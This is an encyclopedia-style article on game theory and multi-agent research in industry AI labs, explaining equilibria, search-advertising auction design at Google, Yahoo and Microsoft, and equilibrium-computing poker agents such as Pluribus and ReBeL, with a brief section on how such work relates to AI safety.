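# Game theory and multi-agent research teams in industry AI labs

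## Games, equilibria and the meanings of safety work

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Its founders illustrated it with poker, and economists and military planners soon found uses for it. Since the early 2000s, technology companies have hired game theory researchers, at first to design the auctions that sell online advertising and later to build programs that play games. Many of these researchers now study language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models learn to write from large amounts of text and can increasingly act on a user's behalf. People disagree about how much this work has made AI safer and how much it has mainly made AI more capable, and the disagreement is hard to follow without a few definitions.

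Most of these researchers have worked at Google, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory, founded in London), Meta (formerly Facebook), Microsoft or OpenAI. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo have employed economists and theoretical computer scientists to study auctions and markets. Meta's researchers worked in Facebook AI Research, where they built agents (programs that choose their own actions) for poker and the board game Diplomacy. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's Game Theory & Multi-Agent team, whose interests ran from computing equilibria to simulated football. OpenAI's researchers in this area have worked mostly on agents that learn by playing against themselves and on supervising models through debate.

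### Games and equilibria

In game theory, a game is any situation that can be described by a set of players, the strategies open to each, and each player's payoff under every combination of strategies. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems built from several large language models (LLMs), adds what each player knows as a fourth element, since a bidder who can see rival bids faces a different problem from one who can't. A pure strategy is one fixed choice, such as always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors. A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities over choices, such as playing each hand with probability one third. Payoffs stand for whatever the player cares about, which need not be selfish.

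A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what the others are doing. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) write this condition as Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy π′ᵢ. Here π is the list of all players' strategies, π₋ᵢ is the list without player i's entry, and Vᵢ is player i's expected payoff. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one such equilibrium if players may mix strategies, which means choosing among them at random.

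The definition is about stability. Nothing in it requires the result to be good for anybody.

### A prisoner's dilemma with numbers

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games*, a UEN Pressbooks textbook chapter. Each cell gives player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
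|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
| Player 1 defects | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 4 by cooperating and 6 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Player 1 does better by defecting in either case, and the same is true for player 2, so both defect and each gets 2. Neither can gain by changing alone, since a lone cooperator gets 1. No other outcome is stable. If both cooperate, either player can go from 4 to 6 by defecting, and if only one cooperates, that player can go from 1 to 2 by defecting. The game's only equilibrium therefore gives each player half of what they would get if both cooperated.

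The exact payoffs don't matter as long as T > R > P > S, the general condition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). T is the temptation to defect alone (6 here), R the reward for joint cooperation (4), P the punishment for joint defection (2) and S the payoff of the lone cooperator (1). Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the game at the RAND Corporation, seem to have thought it refuted the idea that equilibria are the natural solutions of games. In 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the two did not defect every time.

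Nash, who commented on their draft, replied that repeated play is a different game. He described a player who cooperates until the other defects once, then always defects. Let δ be the chance that another round follows each round. With the payoffs in the table, steady cooperation against that player is worth 4/(1 − δ) in total, while defecting now is worth 6 + 2δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation does at least as well when δ is one half or more. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium when the players are likely enough to meet again, though permanent defection is still one too.

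### Where equilibrium is a sound target

The prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree (both prefer 4, 4 to 2, 2) and partly conflict. Rock-paper-scissors, chess and two-player poker are zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Equilibrium is most useful as a guide to play in two-player zero-sum games.

The mathematician John von Neumann proved that in any two-player zero-sum game, a player who chooses her mixed strategy well loses nothing on average by announcing it before her opponent replies. In rock-paper-scissors, if Alice announces that she will always play rock, Bob plays paper and wins. If she announces that she will play each move with probability one third, every reply earns Bob zero on average. The best average payoff she can guarantee by committing first equals the payoff she would get if Bob had to commit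 first, and this number is called the value of the game. Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, derives the result from linear programming, the technique of maximising or minimising a quantity under linear constraints. Alice chooses the probabilities that make a number v as large as possible, on condition that each of Bob's choices leaves her with an average payoff of at least v. Bob chooses the probabilities that make the most she can get as small as possible, and the two answers are equal. Computers solve linear programs efficiently, so they can also find the equilibrium efficiently.

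In these games a strategy is part of an equilibrium exactly when it guarantees the player at least the value of the game. So Alice can play an equilibrium strategy without knowing which equilibrium Bob has in mind, or whether he is playing one. If the rules favour neither side, or the players take turns in each seat, she will not lose on average to anybody. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, observe that the superhuman programs for checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker all came from attempts to approximate an equilibrium rather than to find and exploit an opponent's weaknesses.

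Alice's strategy guarantees her a minimum average payoff. Against someone who always plays rock, the one-third strategy only breaks even on average, while paper wins every time. But a player who switches to paper can be beaten by scissors, so researchers accept the lower winnings. In more complex games the loss is smaller than this example suggests, because an equilibrium strategy profits from many of an opponent's mistakes without having to detect them.

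Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this standard by how much a perfect opponent could win against it. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 a round. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, and playing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. Researchers can use exploitability to grade a strategy without choosing a particular opponent, at least when the game is small enough to compute the perfect reply.

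Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, suits two-player zero-sum games for the same reason. The copies can exploit any weakness the agent has, and training then corrects it. With learning rules that keep regret low (regret is how much better a player would have done by always playing some other action), the average of the strategies played during training approaches an equilibrium.

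### Where it is a weak one

Roughgarden uses a dinner example to show that in some games, players can each follow an equilibrium strategy and still get a bad outcome. Alice prefers Italian food and Bob prefers Thai. Each gets 2 for eating together at their preferred restaurant, 1 for eating together at the other, and 0 for eating alone. Meeting at either restaurant is an equilibrium. But if Alice follows the Italian equilibrium and Bob follows the Thai one, they eat alone and both get 0.

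Alice could have done better by ignoring equilibria. If she picks Italian one time in three, she gets two thirds on average whatever Bob does, a guarantee her equilibrium strategy didn't give her. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) states the general point that, outside zero-sum games, combining strategies from different equilibria can leave players with less than each could have secured alone.

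The same problem arises with more than two players, even when the payoffs sum to zero. Brown and Sandholm illustrate it with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, and players who each compute one independently will almost certainly not end up evenly spaced. When Facebook AI presented Pluribus to the public, it conceded that a player can lose with an exact equilibrium strategy in a game with more than two players. The zero-sum property doesn't help in such games, because any two-player mixed-motive game becomes a three-player zero-sum game with the addition of a dummy player whose payoff offsets the other two.

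Finding an equilibrium is also hard. Nobody knows an algorithm that does so efficiently for two-player games in general, and most theorists doubt that one exists. With many players, even writing the game down takes a lot of memory. Gemp and colleagues mention a game with seven players and 21 actions each, whose payoff table has over 12 billion entries. Their method samples entries as needed and never stores the table.

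How much this matters in practice varies by game. Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player poker using self-play, which has no guarantee of finding an equilibrium in that game. Brown and Sandholm said their goal was to beat people, not to find an equilibrium. In seven-player Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent without human data. It did badly against six agents trained on human play, but one of those agents did very badly against six copies of it. Each kind of agent played well by its own conventions. A plausible explanation is that Diplomacy rewards cooperation much more than poker does, so it matters more that all the players have settled on the same equilibrium.

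### Recommendations, rules and the cost of computing

One remedy is to let something outside the game coordinate the players. A correlated equilibrium is a joint recommendation that no player can gain by disobeying alone, and Roughgarden's example is a traffic light. When two drivers meet at a crossing, a driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, a driver who stops gets 0, and if both go, each gets −5. The light picks one driver at random to go and tells the other to stop. Both do best to obey, because the driver told to go expects the other to wait, and the driver told to stop would expect a crash if they went. Each gets one half on average. Without the light, the only equilibrium that treats the two drivers alike has each of them go one time in six, which gives an average payoff of zero and an occasional crash.

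Correlated equilibria are also much easier to compute than Nash equilibria for games that can be written out in full. But there are even more of them, so the concept gives less precise predictions. Recommendations also cannot produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting gives a player a higher payoff regardless of the recommendation.

Someone has to change the payoffs to achieve that. A fine of 3 for each defector in the table above reduces the payoff for defecting alone from 6 to 3, and the payoff for joint defection to −1 each. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does. This is a small example of mechanism design, which means choosing the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce a wanted result. Auctions are the best-known kind of mechanism.

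Algorithmic game theory studies equilibria and mechanisms together with the computation they require. An economist might be satisfied with a proof that an ideal auction exists, but a computer scientist also wants to know whether it can process millions of bids before a web page loads. Computation also matters for prediction, because it is hard to believe that players will reach an equilibrium that no computer could find in reasonable time. According to Roughgarden, equilibrium computation makes up at most a tenth of the field. Much of the rest concerns auctions and markets, or how much worse a game's equilibria are than its best possible outcome.

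### Three senses of safety

Researchers who describe game theory as useful for AI safety may mean that it helps with supervising a model, preventing harm between agents, or measuring how models behave. These tasks draw on different parts of the theory, and success at one implies little about the others.

A model is difficult to supervise when it knows more than the person checking it. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker judge supervise a more able system. Game theory applies because the supervisor sets the rules. For example, two copies of a model might argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, with one winning whatever the other loses, in the hope that honest argument is the equilibrium strategy. This setup is attractive because an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees a player a minimum expected result against any opponent. The guarantee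 covers only the result in the game, though, and whether winning goes with telling the truth depends on the judge.

Multi-agent safety is the study of harms that arise from interaction among AI agents rather than from one agent alone. Two agents that negotiate for different owners may each do exactly what its owner asked and still end up at 2, 2. An inspector who examined each agent separately would find no fault. Cooperation isn't always safe either. Agents that set prices for two rival shops are also in a prisoner's dilemma, but the customers are better off if the agents defect. So a method that makes agents cooperate more can't count as safety work until someone has asked whom the cooperation harms.

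Researchers measure models' behavior by putting them into games and recording what they do. Hao and colleagues describe GTBench, which tests language models on ten classic games, including auctions and negotiation, and DeepMind's Melting Pot places learning agents in unfamiliar social situations. A language model that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma may be disposed to cooperate, or it may be reproducing one of the many discussions of the game in its training text. A Google Scholar search for the game's name returned 62,000 results in 2025, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A high score for strategic skill is evidence of ability, which may be welcome or alarming depending on how the model uses it.

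The same technique can serve both safety research and capabilities research, which is work whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more. Hao and colleagues report that SPIRAL, a system that trains language models by self-play in zero-sum language games, also improved the models' general problem-solving. In 2022, Gemp and colleagues sorted their team's research under eight headings, none of which was safety. They did describe cooperation between AI agents and their peers, human or artificial, as a key part of their motivation, which is close to preventing harm between agents.

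## Auction theorists at Google, Yahoo and Microsoft, 2002–2015

Search advertising gave technology companies a practical reason to hire game theorists. When somebody searches for "Hawaii", a search engine shows a few paid links alongside the ordinary results. More travel agents want those slots than can have them, and the search engine sells them by auction. Advertisers choose their bids by watching one another, so the auction's rules affect how they behave and how much the search engine earns. These auctions brought in over 98% of Google's $6.14 billion revenue in 2005, according to *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2007).

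Nobody designed search advertising auctions from theory. From 1994, websites mostly sold advertisements at a price per thousand showings, through individually negotiated contracts worth at least a few thousand dollars a month. In 1997 GoTo, which became Overture and later part of Yahoo, let advertisers bid on search terms and pay only when a user clicked. The highest bidder got the top slot, the next highest got the slot below, and each paid their own bid.

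### Why paying your own bid failed

Edelman and his co-authors show what went wrong with an example in which three advertisers, Alice, Bob and Carol, compete for two slots on a page. The top slot gets 200 clicks an hour and the lower slot gets 100. A click is worth $10 to Alice, $4 to Bob and $2 to Carol.

Bob bids $2.01, just enough to beat Carol. Alice then needs to bid only $2.02 for the top slot. Bob outbids her at $2.03, she bids $2.04, and the price keeps climbing. Once it passes about $3, Bob makes more from the lower slot at $2.01 (100 clicks at a profit of $1.99 each) than from the top slot. He goes back to $2.01, Alice lowers her bid to $2.02, and the cycle repeats. No set of fixed bids is an equilibrium, because some bidder can always gain by changing their bid.

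Advertisers therefore had a reason to pay for robots that changed their bids automatically. These robots created no value, and they could greatly reduce the search engine's revenue. Suppose Alice has a robot and other advertisers can change their bids only once a day. Bob knows the robot will outbid him at once, so he settles for the lower slot at $2.01, and the search engine never gets more than $2.02 a click. This would be true even if a click were worth $100 to Alice and $50 to Bob.

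Google removed most of this incentive in February 2002 with a new system, AdWords Select. Its designers recognised that advertisers never want to pay more than one cent above the next bid below theirs, so Google charged that amount automatically. Yahoo later adopted the same rule, which economists call the generalised second-price auction, or GSP.

### The two sets of rules

Under GSP, each advertiser submits a single per-click bid, and the search engine ranks advertisers by bid. For each click, an advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser directly below, plus a cent that the sums here omit because it doesn't affect the argument. If the top slot gets x₁ clicks and the second-highest bid is b₂, the top advertiser pays b₂ × x₁.

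Google refined the auction by multiplying each bid by a quality score, based largely on how likely users were to click on the advertisement, and ranking advertisers by the product. Suppose Alice bids $6 with a quality score of 1 and Bob bids $4 with a score of 2. Bob ranks higher because his product is 8 and Alice's is 6. He pays $3 a click, the smallest bid that would tie him with Alice. The examples below assume equal quality scores.

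The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction (VCG), which bears the names of three economists, uses the same ranking but different payments. Each advertiser pays the total value that the others lose because she is there. To find Alice's payment, the search engine works out what the others' clicks would be worth to them if she left, then subtracts what their clicks are worth with her present. Advertisers above her lose nothing. Each advertiser below her would have moved up a slot, so her payment is the sum, over those advertisers, of

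vₜ × (xₜ₋₁ − xₜ),

where vₜ is what a click is worth to the advertiser in position t and xₜ is the number of clicks in that position. The first advertiser to miss out altogether has xₜ = 0.

If everyone bids truthfully in the example, Alice gets the top slot, Bob gets the lower one and Carol gets nothing. Under GSP, Alice pays Bob's bid of $4 for each of 200 clicks, which is $800, and Bob pays Carol's bid of $2 for each of 100 clicks, which is $200. Under VCG, Bob again pays $200, because without him Carol would have had 100 clicks worth $2 each. Without Alice, Bob would have had 100 more clicks worth $4 each and Carol would have had 100 clicks worth $2 each, so Alice pays $400 + $200 = $600.

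With these numbers, truthful bidding is an equilibrium under GSP. Alice makes (10 − 4) × 200 = $1,200 an hour. If she bid below Bob, she would get the lower slot at $2 a click and make (10 − 2) × 100 = $800.

That changes if the lower slot gets 199 clicks instead of 100. Alice still makes $1,200 by bidding truthfully. If she bids $3, she falls to the lower slot, pays Carol's bid of $2 per click, and makes (10 − 2) × 199 = $1,592. She would pay $402 more by bidding truthfully, for one extra click worth only $10 to her.

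| Clicks in the two slots | Rule | Alice pays | Bob pays | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 100 | GSP | $800 | $200 | $1,000 |
| 200 and 100 | VCG | $600 | $200 | $800 |
| 200 and 199 | GSP | $800 | $398 | $1,198 |
| 200 and 199 | VCG | $402 | $398 | $800 |

*Hourly payments if all three advertisers bid what a click is worth to them.*

Under VCG, Alice has no reason to bid $3. In the case with 199 clicks, she makes $1,598 by bidding truthfully and $1,592 by bidding low. The extra click costs Bob $4, so Alice pays $4 more for something worth $10 to her. An advertiser's profit under VCG equals the total value that everybody gets, minus an amount that her bid can't affect. The search engine chooses the ranking with the highest total value according to the bids, so she does best by bidding her true value. Truthful bidding is therefore a dominant strategy, one that is at least as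 good as any other whatever the other players do. GSP has no dominant strategy in general. With one slot to sell, the two rules are identical, which may be why Google's marketing credited its auction to "Nobel Prize–winning economic theory".

### Where the bids settle

If advertisers don't bid truthfully under GSP, the theory has to predict how they will bid. Edelman and colleagues imagine a clock on which the price per click rises from zero and advertisers drop out along the way. In the earlier example, with slots of 200 and 100 clicks, Carol drops out at $2. Bob, who values a click at $4, can now have the lower slot at $2 a click, which earns him (4 − 2) × 100 = $200. The top slot would earn him the same amount at $3 a click, since (4 − 3) × 200 = $200, so he drops out at $3. Alice then pays $3 × 200 = $600 for the top slot, the same as her VCG payment.

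For any number of slots, the clock auction has a single equilibrium, in which advertisers' payoffs match those under VCG, though their bids differ. An advertiser who learned the others' values beforehand would have no reason to bid differently.

Real ad auctions have no clock, and GSP has other equilibria. Edelman and colleagues focus on those in which no advertiser would gain by swapping places with the one directly above. Among these, the outcome that matches VCG is the best for advertisers and the worst for the search engine. In the example with slots of 200 and 100 clicks, truthful bidding is another such equilibrium, and it brings in $1,000 instead of the $800 under VCG.

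The economist Hal Varian independently analysed the same auction and tested the theory on Google's private data. In *Position Auctions* (2005, published in a journal in 2007), Varian argued that in equilibrium the cost of each extra click must rise as an advertiser moves up the page. If it ever fell, some advertiser would be passing up cheap clicks to buy expensive ones. Varian took 2,425 auctions from a single day and calculated how much the quality scores would have to change for each auction to fit this pattern. The average change was 5.8%, and very few exceeded 10%.

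The fit is good, though the test is fairly lenient. Varian couldn't see what a click was worth to advertisers, so he could check only whether some set of values would explain the prices. He also looked at a single day, while Edelman and colleagues cite other studies in which bids and rankings kept fluctuating under GSP. Still, Varian could use the theory to estimate advertisers' values from prices. For one search term, he found that advertisers were paying around fifty cents for clicks worth about a dollar to them.

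### How the groups formed

Edelman's co-author Michael Schwarz was at the University of California, Berkeley, when they circulated a draft in August 2005, and at Yahoo Research by the time the paper appeared in 2007. That year Yahoo hired Preston McAfee as chief economist, and he ran Yahoo Research's microeconomics group. McAfee had helped design the US government's first auctions of radio spectrum in the 1990s. He later told Price (2018), in *R. Preston McAfee*, that acceptance of economists' perspective was "still fairly fragile" when he arrived.

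McAfee's economists could choose their own topics, but Digitopoly's *Finding Yahoo's way* (2011) reported that they mostly worked on advertising. In *Here's a project description from Yahoo! Research* (2010), Schwarz and Reiley listed the problems that interested them. One was how to price thousands or even millions of different advertising products when nobody knows the demand for each. Another was how to measure the complexity of an auction, since buyers may bid timidly or stay away if taking part is too much effort.

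Google had a group of computer scientists working on its advertising markets by January 2009, when they held a workshop with university researchers. In *Market Algorithms and Optimization Meeting*, Mirrokni and Muthukrishnan (2009) described Google's market as a chance to test economic principles on "a very large number of interacting, self-interested parties". Two of the Google speakers, Jon Feldman and Muthu Muthukrishnan, had already co-written a paper on VCG and the equilibria of search auctions, *Bidding to the Top* (2006). The group became known as Market Algorithms. Its mission, according to Google Research's *Market algorithms*, is to "analyze, design, and deliver economically and computationally efficient marketplaces across Google".

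Microsoft built its groups inside new laboratories. Jennifer Chayes and Christian Borgs, two mathematical physicists who had moved into computer science, founded Microsoft Research New England in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in July 2008. Microsoft (2008) said the lab would explore the boundary between computer science and the social sciences, and economists from MIT and Harvard were soon visiting to work on advertising auctions. Chayes told Knies, in *Microsoft Research New England's Focus*, that the company wanted algorithmic game theory because it dealt with many self-interested parties, such as "advertisers who are paying us to match their ads with keywords". She expected it to produce new business models and better services for customers.

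Microsoft's second group came from Yahoo. In April 2012 Yahoo said it was cutting 2,000 jobs, including some in research, according to MacSurfer's *Microsoft Taps Yahoo Scientists for New York Research Lab*. On 3 May Microsoft opened a New York laboratory with 15 researchers, all from Yahoo, according to the company's statement to The Next Web (2012). Chayes ran both it and the New England laboratory. David Pennock, who had given Edelman and colleagues data and advice for their paper on GSP, became her assistant director. Chayes listed five of the 15 under algorithmic, computational and empirical economics. The New England laboratory hired its first full-time economist, Markus Mobius, and Susan Athey led its empirical economics programme as chief economist. Its projects at that time included a study of how currency movements affected advertising revenue, according to Chayes in *Microsoft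 Research New England*.

McAfee himself moved to Google in 2012 and to Microsoft in 2014, so within seven years he had worked for all three companies.

### What a live auction taught them

These groups could see their theories tested faster than academic economists usually could. Advertisers could change their bids at any time, and Google gave them hourly reports of their clicks. A flaw in the auction rules would show up quickly because somebody would exploit it for profit.

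This also made changes hard to evaluate. Suppose bids have settled under GSP at $10, $3 and $2, with slots of 200 and 100 clicks, so that the search engine makes $800 an hour. If it switches to VCG, Alice's payment falls to $500 until Bob reacts, because the calculation uses Bob's bid of $3 instead of his true value of $4. Revenue drops to $700, then returns to $800 once Bob realises he can safely bid $4. A company that ran a short experiment would conclude that VCG loses money, although long-run revenue is the same. A 2019 abstract on Google Research's page makes the general point that simulations and small experiments miss how advertisers respond to a change in the rules.

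Edelman and colleagues suggest several reasons why Google and Yahoo kept GSP, even though truthful bidding under VCG would have made life simpler for advertisers. VCG is hard to explain to the people who buy advertisements. Advertisers might also have been slow to stop bidding low after a switch, and nobody could be sure what would happen to revenue.

Real advertisers also differ from those in the model. Most have a budget, and Mirrokni and Muthukrishnan noted that truthfulness is impossible in repeated auctions with budgets and may not even be the right goal. Some also make mistakes. McAfee told Price about a bidder who accidentally added three zeros to his bid. Under a second-price rule, such a bidder goes broke only if somebody else makes a similar mistake. McAfee concluded that designers should prefer simple rules unless a complicated one brings a large gain in efficiency.

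Revenue mattered most to the companies, but their researchers also studied other outcomes. Google's team compared ways of managing advertisers' budgets by how well the advertisers did under each. In *Economics and Computation* (2019), Microsoft Research's group wrote about designing markets with "socially desirable properties".

None of these groups included AI safety among its published aims in this period. The self-interested parties they worried about were advertisers, and the groups turned to language models only much later. They met some problems that multi-agent safety researchers would recognise, such as the robots that drove up one another's bids. At Google's 2009 workshop, Silvio Micali of MIT spoke on designing auctions that work even when bidders collude. But the aim in such cases was to protect the auction and the seller's income. McAfee came closer to a safety question in 2018,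 after he had left Microsoft, when he considered how regulators could tell whether pricing software was colluding. Courts treat a wink and a nod between rival firms as an illegal agreement to fix prices, and he asked what the equivalent would be for machines. He called the problem "uncharted territory".

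## Equilibrium computation at DeepMind and Facebook, from 2015

Researchers at DeepMind and Facebook tried to compute how to play games with fixed rules, such as poker and Stratego, whereas the economists at Google, Yahoo and Microsoft studied auctions whose rules their employers could change. These games have hidden information, because a player can't see the other side's cards or the ranks of its pieces. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had solved a two-player form of Texas hold'em poker with fixed bet sizes, meaning that their strategy was so close to equilibrium that no opponent could expect to win a noticeable amount against it. They used a form of counterfactual regret minimisation. Much of the later work at DeepMind and Facebook either extends that method or tries to do without it.

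DeepMind had the larger group. Gemp and colleagues list 27 members of its Game Theory & Multi-Agent team in 2022. Besides computing equilibria, members trained agents to negotiate and form alliances, learned auction rules from data, analysed football matches, and recast standard machine learning problems as games. In one of these games, each player controls a direction in a dataset and is rewarded for capturing more of the data's variation, but penalised for pointing the same way as another player. The team also released OpenSpiel, a free library of games and algorithms that its researchers were still using in 2026.

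Facebook's group formed around Noam Brown, who joined Facebook AI in 2018 while finishing a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. He and Tuomas Sandholm had already built Libratus, which beat four professionals at two-player poker. At Facebook he worked with Anton Bakhtin, Adam Lerer and others, first on poker and then on Diplomacy.

### Regret matching

Regret matching is a rule for deciding how often to play each action. After every round, the player works out how much more each action would have earned than she actually got, and adds the difference to a running total for that action. She then plays each action in proportion to its total and ignores the negative totals:

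σ(a) = max(R(a), 0) / Σ max(R(b), 0)

Here σ(a) is the probability of playing action a, R(a) is its total regret so far, and the sum runs over every available action b. If no action has positive total regret, the player plays all actions equally often.

Suppose Alice plays rock against Bob's paper and loses 1. Paper would have tied, so her regret for paper is 0 − (−1) = 1. Scissors would have won, so her regret for scissors is 1 − (−1) = 2. Her regret for rock is 0. She therefore plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3 in the next round.

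If Bob now switches to rock, this strategy earns Alice 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3 on average. Rock would have earned 0, so its total rises by 1/3. The total for paper rises by 4/3 to 7/3, and the total for scissors falls by 2/3 to 4/3. Her next strategy is rock 1/12, paper 7/12 and scissors 1/3. She now plays paper more often, but still sometimes plays scissors because of the first round.

Whatever Bob does, Alice's total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so her average regret per round shrinks towards zero. When both players use the rule, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. Suppose neither player's average regret exceeds 0.01 after many rounds. Each player's best fixed reply to the other's average strategy would then have earned at most 0.01 a round more than that player actually got. Their actual earnings cancel out, so the two best replies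 together earn at most 0.02 a round. Neither average strategy can therefore lose more than 0.02 a round to a perfect opponent.

This argument covers only the averages. The strategies that the players use in any particular round may never settle down.

### From one decision to a whole game

Alice could apply regret matching to complete plans for playing a hand of poker, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of decisions in the hand. In 2007, Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) and showed that she can instead apply regret matching separately at each decision point. Each decision point is an information set, a group of situations that a player can't tell apart because only the hidden cards differ.

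Suppose Alice holds a queen and faces a bet. Folding costs her 1 chip, and calling would win her 0.5 on average against the hands that Bob bets. If she currently folds half the time, she loses 0.25 on average. Her regret for calling is 0.75 and her regret for folding is −0.75. CFR multiplies both regrets by the probability that the deal and Bob's choices lead to this point, leaving out Alice's own earlier choices. If that probability is 10%, CFR adds 0.075 to the total regret for calling.

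This weighting is called "counterfactual" because it treats Alice as if she had tried to reach the decision. Without it, she might never correct a mistake at a decision her current strategy avoids. Keeping regret low at every information set also keeps it low for the whole game, so in two-player zero-sum games the average strategies approach an equilibrium.

### Pluribus

No-limit Texas hold'em has too many decision points for a computer to treat each one separately. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm describe how Pluribus, their program for the six-player game, simplifies it. Players may bet any whole number of dollars from $100 to $10,000, but Pluribus considers only 1 to 14 bet sizes, depending on the situation. It also treats similar hands, such as a nine-high and a ten-high straight, as the same hand when it plans for later betting rounds.

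Six copies of the program played this simplified game against one another, using a version of CFR that samples possible hands instead of going through them all. Play begins at random, so the earliest rounds are the worst. After 100 rounds, ordinary CFR gives the first round a weight of 1/100. Early in training, Pluribus weights each round by its number, which cuts the first round's weight to about 1/5,000. Training took eight days on one server, and Brown and Sandholm put the cost at about $144 at cloud computing prices. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019), Pluribus needed 12,400 core hours, compared with around 15 million for Libratus.

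The result is a rough strategy for the whole game, which Pluribus mostly follows in the first betting round. After that, it searches for a better strategy for the current hand. Chess programs look a few moves ahead and give each resulting position a value, but this fails when information is hidden. Suppose Alice secretly chooses rock, paper or scissors and Bob replies without seeing her choice. If a program assumes that Bob will play each move a third of the time, all of Alice's moves are worth zero. The program might then pick rock for her every time, and Bob would switch to paper.

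Pluribus avoids this by letting every player choose among five strategies for the rest of the game when the search reaches its depth limit. Opponents in the search can then exploit an unbalanced strategy.

In the main test, 13 professionals played 10,000 hands, five of them at a time, against one copy of Pluribus. It won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or $4.80, since the big blind, a compulsory bet, was $100. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* describes this win rate as very high. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson also each played 5,000 hands against five copies, which won 32 thousandths per hand overall and 25 against Ferguson. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist who was not involved in the work, said in Scientific American's *Humans Fold* that nobody had been sure the techniques from two-player poker would be enough at this level.

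Sandholm's company Strategy Robot holds a licence to apply his laboratory's technology to defence and intelligence, and Pluribus incorporates large parts of that technology. Carnegie Mellon said the poker code written with Facebook would not be used for defence.

### ReBeL

Pluribus searched only during play, after its training had ended. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, also searched during training and learned from the results. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) introduced ReBeL, a program that does the same in games with hidden cards.

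A simple card game illustrates their idea. Each of two players gets one private card from a deck of 52 and may fold, call or raise. Now suppose only a referee can see the cards. On her turn, Alice announces how likely she would be to take each action with each possible card, which makes 156 probabilities. The referee looks at her real card and picks an action for her at random, using the probabilities for that card. Everybody can then update the chance that each player holds each card. The state of the game is the public betting plus these 104 chances, all of which are common knowledge. If the players know each other's strategies, as game theorists often assume, they should play the same way with the referee as in the original game.

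Brown and colleagues call such a state a public belief state. Unlike an ordinary poker position, it has a definite value that a neural network can learn to estimate. ReBeL starts from one of these states and uses CFR to solve the game a few moves ahead, with the network estimating the values of the states where the search stops. It records the result as a training example, moves to one of those states, and repeats until the hand ends.

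Real opponents don't announce their strategies, so ReBeL can't know the true belief state during a match. Brown and colleagues proved that its play is still close to equilibrium on average if it runs the same procedure, stops at a randomly chosen round of CFR, and assumes that everyone is following the strategies from that round, though any particular choice may look odd. The proof assumes a two-player zero-sum game and an accurately trained network.

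ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a leading two-player specialist, by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands. The standard deviation was 69, so luck is an unlikely explanation, though Kim was the only human opponent. Libratus had beaten him by 29, with a standard deviation of 78. ReBeL also used much less poker knowledge than earlier programs, which matters for using the method elsewhere. It needed far more hardware than Pluribus, using up to 128 machines with eight graphics processors each to generate training data.

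Brown and colleagues suggested auctions, negotiation, cybersecurity and self-driving cars as possible uses for ReBeL. They saw cheating at online poker as the most immediate risk, because ReBeL could adapt within seconds to bet sizes and chip counts that older programs would handle badly. Partly for this reason, they kept the poker code private and released a version for the game Liar's Dice.

### Policy-space response oracles

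DeepMind's researchers also wanted a method for games such as laser tag, where nobody could list every decision point. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. A policy is a complete rule for playing a game, and an oracle is any procedure that finds a best response. PSRO keeps a short list of policies and treats the choice among them as a small game:

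1. Play the listed policies against one another and put the average results in a payoff table.
2. Compute an equilibrium of that table, which is a mix of the listed policies.
3. Fix the opponents to that mix and train a new policy to beat it.
4. Add the new policy to the list, fill in the missing results, and go back to step 2.

In rock-paper-scissors, starting from a list that contains only rock, the process runs like this:

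| Policies in the table | Equilibrium of the table | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing does better than break even |

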